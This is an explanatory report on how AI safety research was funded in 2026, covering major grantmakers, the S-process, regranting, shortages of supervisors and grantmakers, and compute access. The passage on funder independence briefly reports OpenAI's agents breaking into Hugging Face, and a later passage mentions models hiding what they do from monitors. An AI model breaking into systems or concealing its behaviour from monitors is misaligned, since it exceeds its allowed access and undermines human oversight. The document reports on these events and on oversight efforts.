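Grantmakers can also decide what work is missing and look for someone to do it. They might persuade a researcher to leave a company and start an organisation, or ask an existing grantee what it would do with three times the money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, got an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, approved 12 days after the first conversation.

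Coefficient's grantmakers encouraged two established grantees to bring them bigger plans:

- Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36 million in November 2025.
- Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double its support from Coefficient in the previous four. It plans to roughly triple its capacity and add programmes on the economics of AI.

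Coefficient has awarded its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to expand rigorous research on alignment. The grant is larger than Coefficient's total funding for technical AI safety in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants averaging under $800,000.

Putting so much money in one place gives a team the security to hire senior people and plan experiments that nobody could run on $800,000. If the programme has a minimum useful size, dividing its money into 200 grants would waste it. The drawback is that the outcome depends on a few people's judgement, whereas a grantmaker who misjudges one of 200 grants leaves the other 199 unaffected. Coefficient announced the Resolution grant in July 2026, so it is far too early to judge from results whether concentrating the money was wise.

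Berger argues from experience that the search is worth the effort. He writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the funding bar, but that there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation themselves. This takes much more work per dollar at the start than renewing an existing grant. He also describes a trap in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Such a funder would turn down a good idea that didn't fit its plan, even if the idea cleared the bar.

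People outside funders' networks are at the greatest disadvantage. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. The six funders on Manifund's list that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million between them, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient's calls give outsiders somewhat more opportunity to apply. One of them, Project Tailwind, invites would-be founders to propose new AI safety organisations, lists projects that Coefficient already wants, and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

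### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several outsiders make decisions without having to agree. Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed its method, the S-process ("S" for simulation). Each round has five stages.

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, known as Speculators, each have roughly $400,000–500,000 to give away quickly. A grant from one of them guarantees the applicant a place in the round.
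2. Evaluators called recommenders read the applications. For each one, they estimate the value of the first dollar and how that value falls as the project gets more money.
3. The recommenders discuss their estimates and adjust them.
4. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, by setting how much he values the first dollar that each of them directs and how fast that value falls.
5. A program simulates handing out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and from there to the application that this recommender currently values most. The funder can then adjust the results and, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund stresses, always has the final say.

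Suppose a recommender has $600,000 and likes two projects. She values the first dollar to project X at 10 and the first dollar to project Y at 6. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million for X and $600,000 for Y. X gets the first $400,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The two projects split the remaining $200,000 equally, so X ends up with $500,000 and Y with $100,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 5. This applies the rule of equal marginal value, from the example of areas A and B, to one person's opinions.

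A project doesn't need majority support under this method. In 2025 the six recommenders in the Main Track gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, only $46,000, so a committee vote might well have left it with almost nothing. But the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, a panel looking for ways to avoid concentrations of power, gave it $1.56 million.

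The fund adds a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages all the recommenders' estimates, to give some weight to broad approval. The research organisation FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 through this synthetic recommender, as one would expect for a project that many recommenders rate fairly well but few rank first.

The results depend heavily on who the recommenders are and how much the funder trusts them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned its main 2026 round with a large budget for the Main Track and small ones for the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track (which looks for ways to use AI to help the disempowered). The money ended up elsewhere:

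| Recommenders | Estimate for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean | no estimate | $10.40 million | $3.58 million |

Every recommender can evaluate every eligible application, so a track's total mostly shows how much money its three or six recommenders directed, rather than how much went to projects on the track's theme. In the 2025 round, the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million. Across the whole round, $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone, $10.71 million to those aimed at both freedom and fairness, and more than half of the money to those aimed at neither. In 2026, the money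 came to about $10.4 million for each Freedom Track recommender and $2.2 million for each Main Track recommender. The fund appoints new recommenders for each round, so an applicant's prospects could change a good deal from year to year even if the project stays the same.

The S-process is also slow. A round takes six to eight months, although most organisations approved for a Speculation Grant get it within a month. Applicants who are refused one rarely reach the recommenders, and the fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Independent researchers can only get money through a charity that agrees to receive it on their behalf.

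The 2026 round had further problems. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not advance. The company had asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants, and later said that its earlier messages had wrongly implied that the panel could veto them. After announcing the results, the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Although the funders had delegated the evaluation, somebody still had to decide which grants they were willing to be publicly associated with.

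Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to be a faster version. It plans monthly rounds and charges 5% on top of the grants to pay for the platform and the evaluators. By 1 November, Manifund reported that the first round seemed to have been decided, at about $45 million, but Lightcone had not published a list of recipients.

### Regranting and fast small grants

Regranting means giving another person or organisation a budget and letting them choose. Examples include the Speculators and Manifund's "regrantors", who each make independent decisions, sometimes within days. Manifund publishes every grant. A regrantor who knows a subfield well can recognise a promising student or an odd idea that a central office would never hear about. But she is also likely to know the applicants personally, which makes favouritism harder to rule out, and she may never hear of equally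 good people in other countries or professions.

Some large foundations give away far more per employee than Coefficient does because they regrant, which means passing money to other grantmakers. Berger says that moving grantmaking staff from the funder's payroll to a grantee's doesn't necessarily make grantmaking much more efficient. He accepts regranting where there is a distinctive case for it, and in September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact.

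BlueDot specialises in fast, small grants. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and applicants get a decision in five days on average. By 1 November it had made 1,181 of these grants, worth $3.5 million, or just under $3,000 each. Its Career Transition Grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, take about 12 days to process and had averaged nearly $60,000.

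A mistake costs little at $3,000, so a grantmaker can back someone with no track record. But a grantmaker who decides in five days can't check a research plan carefully, and $3,000 won't pay for a research team or a large experiment. Small grants work best if a larger funder later funds the projects that go well, so BlueDot offers some of its grantees introductions to Coefficient and Longview.

Organisations that make small grants can also close. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100–200 grants a year up to 2024, many of them to individuals, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published none of its grants by November. An independent researcher who relied on the old fund in 2024 would have needed another source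 of money two years later, even though total funding was growing very fast.

### Does it matter where the money comes from?

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz has also become a donor to the alternatives to Coefficient. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, and planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. If he and Tuna changed their minds about AI safety, all three funds would lose funding at once.

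The decisions are less concentrated than the money. Twelve recommenders helped decide where Moskovitz's $29 million went, and Coefficient's own staff may well have refused some of those projects. So an applicant whom Coefficient has turned down can still seek money from the same donor by another route. This protects the field against one team's blind spots, but not against the loss of the donor.

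Coefficient has responded by looking for more donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz, more than twice as much as the year before and about a fifth of its giving across all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses matching pledges, under which a grantee receives part of its money only if others donate too. Of the $1.6 million it recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, nearly $1.4 million depended on matching donations. These pledges encourage grantees to find other supporters, but an organisation doing unpopular work may fail to raise the match and lose the money.

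Independence from AI companies is a separate problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood had philanthropic funding, so it didn't need a fee from the company it was examining. Berger defends the arrangement, arguing that governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

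That defence is strongest when the philanthropist has no stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, owns a large part of OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience work. Research showing that OpenAI's models were dangerous could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. TNW reports no case of a donor suppressing or altering a finding, and the foundation may behave well. But a funder can usually influence research without altering findings, by choosing other projects, and outsiders have little chance of noticing when it hasn't published its grants.

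Coefficient faces a milder form of the same criticism, because it is popular with Anthropic executives and expects donations from people who hold Anthropic shares. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) raised the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it was definitely not, and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. In October Coefficient explained that, by default, it and Good Ventures donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from policies that its grantees support.

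This policy removes one conflict of interest, but future donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares will still have a stake in the company, and Coefficient will want them to keep giving. Astralis is stricter and refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. It says it has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, but its policy rules out what may become the largest source of new donations. A group that audits AI companies could defend its findings more easily if some of its money came from a funder like Astralis, even if Coefficient could cover the whole budget.

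Funding may also rise and fall with AI share prices. TNW argues that if those prices collapse, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just when the case for scrutiny grows stronger. The field has lost a major donor to a crash before. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

For now, the argument applies better to money funders expect than to money they have. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 13% of Manifund's total, while most of Coefficient's wealth comes from Facebook, so it is exposed to the technology market but isn't a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether a crash would make scrutiny more urgent depends on its cause. If investors sold because AI progress had stalled, researchers would have more time and could manage with less money each year. A crash after a serious accident would be much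 worse, because the need for research would rise as donations fell. Multi-year grants would give some protection. Redwood and Epoch AI, with two and three years of promised support, would have time to look for other donors, but someone living on a $3,000 grant would not.

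## Why are researchers and grantmakers in short supply?

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are on course to nearly triple in 2026. The number of people who can do the research or judge it for a funder can't grow that fast, because experienced people have to train most of the newcomers. This shortage limits the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money it can use well in a given period.

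### How many people work on AI safety?

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, so the total grew by an average of 40% a year.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the relevant staff at each. The curves he fitted to the years since 2010 give yearly growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates are less reliable than the total because his table has only one staff figure per organisation. The technical curve therefore seems to count 40 people at Anthropic, its 2025 figure, in every year from 2021, which would hide any growth inside the company.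 The non-technical jump from 100 people to 500 is probably partly due to a more complete list, since 100 of the 500 are at four organisations that already existed in 2019.

Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff, rather than his figure of 10, and that he had missed many academics and Chinese groups. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics.

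Undercounting looks like the bigger problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 people reached by the training organisation BlueDot Impact now work full time in AI safety. That is about nine-tenths of McAleese's count, and BlueDot, which has seven staff, is unlikely to have taught that much of the field. Either his count is too low or BlueDot includes jobs that he would leave out.

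### Many juniors, few supervisors

Many people are trying to enter AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's estimate of the whole workforce, even though many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, studied why organisations still struggle to hire. Its researcher John Teichman held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main limit for technical organisations is the number of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, whatever the organisation's budget. An organisation that can't supervise more people therefore hires only those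 who can work almost alone from the start.

MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments within an established research agenda, Connectors create new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage projects and help others put results to use. Employers currently want Iterators most. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments, and demand for Amplifiers was growing too. The hardest skill to find or teach was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and plan a project of the right size without constant guidance.

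Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. AI companies also need engineers to build safety measures into their products without making them worse at other tasks. They mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering teams, because nobody can learn the work outside such a company.

MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It chose the organisations itself and interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. It did not systematically check how well its similar 2024 report had predicted demand. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it depends on donors who want more researchers. The main finding doesn't especially help MATS, though, because a programme that mostly trains juniors would look more useful if juniors were scarce.

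*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a shortage of supervisors, but this is weaker support than it seems because the review relies heavily on MATS, including Teichman's study. It reports that research managers are hard to find too. They help researchers plan and finish their work and needn't be outstanding researchers, so the field could look for some of its supervisors among good managers.

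The review also gives some reason to doubt that so many fellows will go on to work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If this year's fellows did equally well, at least 1,600 people would join a field that had about 1,100 in 2025. These figures may overstate the growth, since some fellows probably attend several programmes and the field is probably larger than McAleese's count. Even so, the less prestigious programmes are unlikely to match MATS's rate.

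### Are organisers scarcer than researchers?

80,000 Hours argues that the field is especially short of people who recruit, train and organise others. It cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that do this work, of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only 300 in other fellowships. The ratio is weak evidence of a shortage, since a field may need only one organiser for every seven researchers.

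Unfilled jobs are better evidence of a shortage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes many openings for generalists that draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations staff seem to be the hardest to find. An organisation may be unable to grow without a good head of operations, so filling that post could let it hire several researchers.

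Employers create part of this shortage by asking for people who already know AI safety well. The review claimed that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, its author replied that such people exist but are hard to find as a group. Another reader pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in organising, and suggested that AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places. If so, the problem is more recruitment than supply. The review accepts that organisations can usually hire outsiders for finance or legal work. Someone who decides which researchers to train needs more knowledge of the field, but a capable organiser could learn some of it on the job if a colleague had time to teach them.

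Nobody has measured whether adding an organiser would do more good than adding a research supervisor. The field can be short of both, because both roles need experienced people who make others more productive, and the field's fellowships mostly produce junior researchers.

### Why can't money fix this quickly?

Take an invented field in which 100 supervisors each take on three juniors. After three years, one junior in five becomes a supervisor. The 300 juniors produce 60 new supervisors, so if none of the original ones leave, the field now has 160:

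growth per year = (160 ÷ 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 17%

Suppose each of the 400 people costs $300,000 a year, for a total of $120 million. Donors then triple the budget to $360 million. If the number of people grows 17% a year, the field will have enough people after one year to spend about $140 million at the old salaries. The other $220 million could be spent on higher pay or compute, or saved. The field would need seven years to employ enough people to use the whole budget at the old salaries.

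In general, if each supervisor takes j juniors and a share p of them become supervisors after t years,

growth per year = (1 + j × p)^(1/t) − 1

The formula doesn't include the budget, so money speeds up growth only if it changes one of the three numbers or brings in supervisors trained elsewhere. The table shows the effects of some hypothetical changes.

| Change | Supervisors after three years | Growth per year |
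|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 17% |
| Higher pay keeps more juniors, and 3 in 10 become supervisors | 190 | 24% |
| 30 experienced people join from other professions | 190 | 24% |
| AI tools save time, and each supervisor takes four juniors | 180 | 22% |
| All three | 250 | 36% |

Higher pay helps if promising junior staff would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries. But raising salaries doesn't improve anyone's research taste, and hiring a supervisor from another safety organisation doesn't increase the total number of supervisors. Charities also can't outbid AI companies, which can pay some employees millions of dollars.

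Hiring mid-career people is the quickest way to add supervisors because they are already trained, but the effect fades unless recruitment grows with the field. If another 30 people join in the next three years, growth falls from 24% to 21% because the field is larger. Employers also complain that experienced candidates often don't share their mission, and that those who do are mostly junior. Teaching AI safety to someone with 15 years of management experience takes time, though probably less than turning a new graduate into a manager.

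AI tools could raise or lower the growth rate. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers gain much more from coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. A supervisor might use the time she saves to take on a fourth junior. But if she takes on only two and uses AI agents in place of a third, growth falls to 12%. Her team may produce more this year, but the field would train fewer future supervisors.

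Giving each supervisor more juniors may not produce more new supervisors. If 100 supervisors each took five juniors instead of three, and less mentoring for each junior cut the share who become supervisors from 20% to 12%, the 500 juniors would produce 60 supervisors, the same number as the 300 did before.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30–60 people worldwide work full time as AI safety grantmakers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. As a grantmaker at Coefficient, he regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its standard for funding, mostly because nobody had time to assess them.

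In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued for hiring more grantmakers. He wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had already closed one call for proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time initiating grants.

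The $30 million is believable as an average. Dividing Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 among Hazell's 30–60 grantmakers, some of whom work elsewhere, gives $17–33 million each. But the figure overstates what a new hire adds if colleagues would have made some of the same grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, several other major funders also report that staff capacity limits their giving, and junior grantmakers outside Coefficient probably won't move as much as $30 million. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient.

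Coefficient gets plenty of applicants but regularly hires fewer people than it planned because too few meet its standard. Muehlhauser said it had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, but a rejected applicant later posted what appeared to be the rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser also said that generalist roles often suit people straight from university, but that Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Research is limited in much the same way.

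Another reason for caution, according to Hazell, is that a manager can review a researcher's work before it goes anywhere but has a harder time checking a grantmaker's judgement, and a mistake can have worse consequences. But he thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly in the past. By his rough count, the programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, and the programme staff then grew by a factor of 2–2.5 by the end of 2025, or about 26–36% a year.

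Small teams have grown much faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that in a year Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. Funders are also starting to train people. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship in which trainees investigate grants and help write calls for proposals under a Coefficient grantmaker.

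Some readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 workers, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 workers per grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations, and many of the workers are at companies or in government and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if someone funded them, and that creating an organisation takes much longer than renewing a grant. Both points seem right. Looking after existing grantees can't explain the shortage, so the case for more grantmakers depends on the value of finding or creating new grantees.

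### If money is plentiful, why do good organisations lack it?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in the comments that he could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well, including METR and MATS. The fund's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient should be able to use it too, and that otherwise the fund may be doing harm.

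Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still be short of money:

- **It wants to depend less on Coefficient.** More Coefficient staff can't solve this, but more donors can. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grants from Good Ventures. That is also a sales pitch, but one would expect a gap if good organisations want a second source of money. The scarcity may be easing, as Manifund notes that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.
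- **More money would do good, but too little per dollar to clear the bar.** This is a sound reason for refusing a grant, but it has nothing to do with a shortage of staff. The bar may also be too high if the alternative is leaving money in the bank, because Coefficient itself argues that money is worth more now than in two years, as organisations need time to hire and plan.
- **It found a use for more money soon after its last grant.** Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months. Larger grants would avoid some of the extra work, as would a second instalment that depends on meeting agreed targets.
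- **It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate.** Another grantmaker would help most directly here, as long as training her doesn't take up the time of the people already working through the queue.

So the shortage of staff explains the last two reasons but not the first two. Muehlhauser didn't say how many organisations each reason covered, so nobody outside Coefficient can tell how much good the next grantmaker would do. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, which makes it less likely that Coefficient had overlooked them. Coefficient could easily help by telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applies to which applicant, as a third reader suggested. The fund could then support organisations that want a second donor and be more careful with those that Coefficient had judged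 too weak.

Coefficient could also spend less time on each grant. Hazell wrote in June that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, and by September Coefficient had shortened its investigations and removed steps from its approval process. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The shortage therefore came partly from how Coefficient chose to work. Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact.

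When his team was compared with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Muehlhauser replied that the two do different work. The fund chooses among applications, while his team expected to spend most of its new staff time on strategy and on initiating grants, which takes far longer. Whether Coefficient needs many more grantmakers therefore depends on how well the grants it initiates turn out. One commenter, Aaron Scher, said he had seen no evidence strong enough to settle this and suspected that this kind of grantmaking is very hard.

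Most of the public evidence is success stories. For example, Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly, because both had other offers. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. These stories don't show how often grants that funders initiate fail, but a funder could publish that rate without naming anyone.

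### Which research loses out?

When a funder is shorter of staff time than money, it has reason to investigate large grants first. Suppose a $100,000 project would do 3 units of good and a $5 million project would do 50, and each takes two weeks to investigate. The small project does three times as much good per dollar, but the large one does almost 17 times as much per week of staff time. A grantmaker that completes 25 investigations a year needs an average grant of $1.2 million to give away $30 million. BlueDot avoids the problem by keeping its investigations of small grants very short and deciding in five days.

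Candidates who are already known to an organisation's staff or their colleagues also have an advantage. MATS found that the most persuasive evidence about a candidate is having worked with her, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors routinely praise their students. Relying on trusted colleagues is reasonable when a bad hire would do serious damage, but it shuts out capable people who lack those connections. Interviewees suggested that fellowship mentors should fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would inform employers who don't know the mentor, though only about people who had won a place on a fellowship. Some interviewees also proposed four-week work trials, which would let organisations test four or five times as many candidates but would produce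 less research.

Established research agendas have an advantage because supervisors can most easily train people in the work they already do, and employers currently want juniors who can do that work. Unusual ideas can also go unfunded without anybody having judged them to be bad. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that when Coefficient isn't doing something an outsider would like, the reason is often that staff lack the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

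Grants that grantmakers initiate themselves can work against this preference, because the grantmakers look for gaps that no applicant has filled. Hazell found that even a week spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities. But the grantmaker decides which gaps matter and still needs a founder she trusts. An unknown person with an idea outside the funder's plans gains little from such grants, and may do better with a small grant to produce a first result.

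## What do computing power and other facilities make possible?

How far a small grant goes depends on what a project needs besides researchers' time. A philosopher writing about AI governance needs only a laptop, while a team studying how deception develops as a company trains its largest model needs many chips. The team also needs the company's permission, which no grantmaker can give.

### What different kinds of research cost to run

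The table estimates costs for four hypothetical projects. It uses two hourly prices for renting an H100 chip in October 2026, $2.74 in actual transactions and $4.50 on demand from Nebius. For paid access to AI models, it assumes $10 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by. Real projects can easily cost ten times more or less.

| Kind of research | Invented project | Cost of the compute |
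|---|---|---|
| Theory and policy | A mathematical model on a laptop | Close to zero |
| Experiments on small open models | Eight H100s for a month | $16,000–26,000 |
| Tests through paid access to a commercial model | 100,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens | $10,000 |
| Experiments on a frontier model's weights or training | 1,000 H100s for a month | $2.0–3.3 million |

Theoretical research is cheap, even when it concerns expensive computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled how an AI company should divide its chips between customers, safety research and work on more capable models, and the model runs in a web browser. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write code, so some theorists now need a little paid access to AI models. Nearly all the money for work like this goes to researchers' time. Manifund reports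 that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round, or about $16,500 each.

Experiments on open models need chips because the researcher runs the model herself. This also lets her read the model's weights (the numbers set during training), change them and train the model further. The minimum number of chips depends on memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80, so she needs two chips just to run it. Training all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 chips. Shortcuts such as adjusting only a small part of the model greatly reduce the memory needed. Even so, a group with one or two chips will usually pick a smaller model,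 and then can't be sure that its result holds for larger ones.

These budgets also leave out the cost of making the model. Outsiders can study an open model only because somebody else paid to train it and then released it. Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation are contributing $152 million to open models from Ai2, a non-profit institute, according to Wells's *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*.

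Researchers who pay for access to a commercial model can see what it writes but not its weights. This is enough for many tests of behaviour, and it lets small groups work on models they could never afford to train. Manifund lists a $5 million fund from the company Mercor that pays these access fees, along with researchers' hours, for institutions in the United States and Britain. Examining a model's internal calculations would be useful with models that recognise tests, but paid access doesn't allow this.

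One example of the most expensive kind of work comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI systems cleverer than themselves. In December 2023 the team released a paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. Researchers elsewhere can try the same idea on open models, but only a company's own staff can readily try it on the company's best unreleased model.

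### How large is the gap between companies and everyone else?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure is about $109 million a day. At that rate, the $50 million a year that Nvidia has promised British safety researchers would cover 11 hours of Anthropic's spending.

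Total spending exaggerates the gap in safety research, because it also pays for serving customers and building better models. Anthropic says about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If research took only a tenth of the third-quarter spending, 6% of that would be $60 million in three months, still more than Nvidia's British programme provides in a year. This estimate is crude because one week may not be typical of the quarter, but research probably takes more than a tenth of the spending.

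Some of the growth in computing power is at companies that present safety as part of their purpose. Safe Superintelligence, which says it is working on powerful and "robustly aligned" AI, will increase its compute about tenfold under a partnership that Nvidia (2026) announced in July. The added compute helps researchers elsewhere only if the company publishes what it learns.

### Which questions does this leave to company staff?

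Money alone would not close the gap. Redwood Research's new grant of more than $70 million could rent 1,000 H100s for a month many times over, but Redwood still couldn't run the last experiment in the table on a leading commercial model unless the model's developer gave it access.

Only staff at frontier AI companies can answer some questions directly. They can find out when in a training run a model begins to hide what it is doing, or whether different training data would have prevented it. They can also test whether a monitoring system catches misbehaviour by AI agents working inside the company. Outsiders can look for similar effects in open models, but they can't check that the frontier model developed in the same way.

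Some models never reach outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a model that Anthropic describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and is keeping for internal use, so a university can't buy access to it.

Companies share unpublished information with a few organisations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. None of this took much computing power. Information is the scarce resource in this kind of research, and a company can share it using very little compute.

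Access became more formal in November, when OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic is planning something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

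Assessors could use these arrangements to answer many questions about existing models, but questions about training are harder. An assessor who examines a finished model can't tell what a different training run would have produced unless the company pays for that run. The number of organisations is also small, and a researcher with an unusual idea may not work for any of them.

An outside researcher may instead join an AI company to get access to its frontier models. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, suggests that access may tempt outside experts even more than pay, although an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. Each researcher who joins a company leaves one fewer independent critic. A grant for chips won't do much to keep researchers who leave mainly for access to the models.

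### Promises of compute for safety

Safety staff at an AI company still have to compete for its chips. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. The team had about 25 people when the company closed it in May 2024. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

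*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's actual share of computing power at 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware. The account is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources said.

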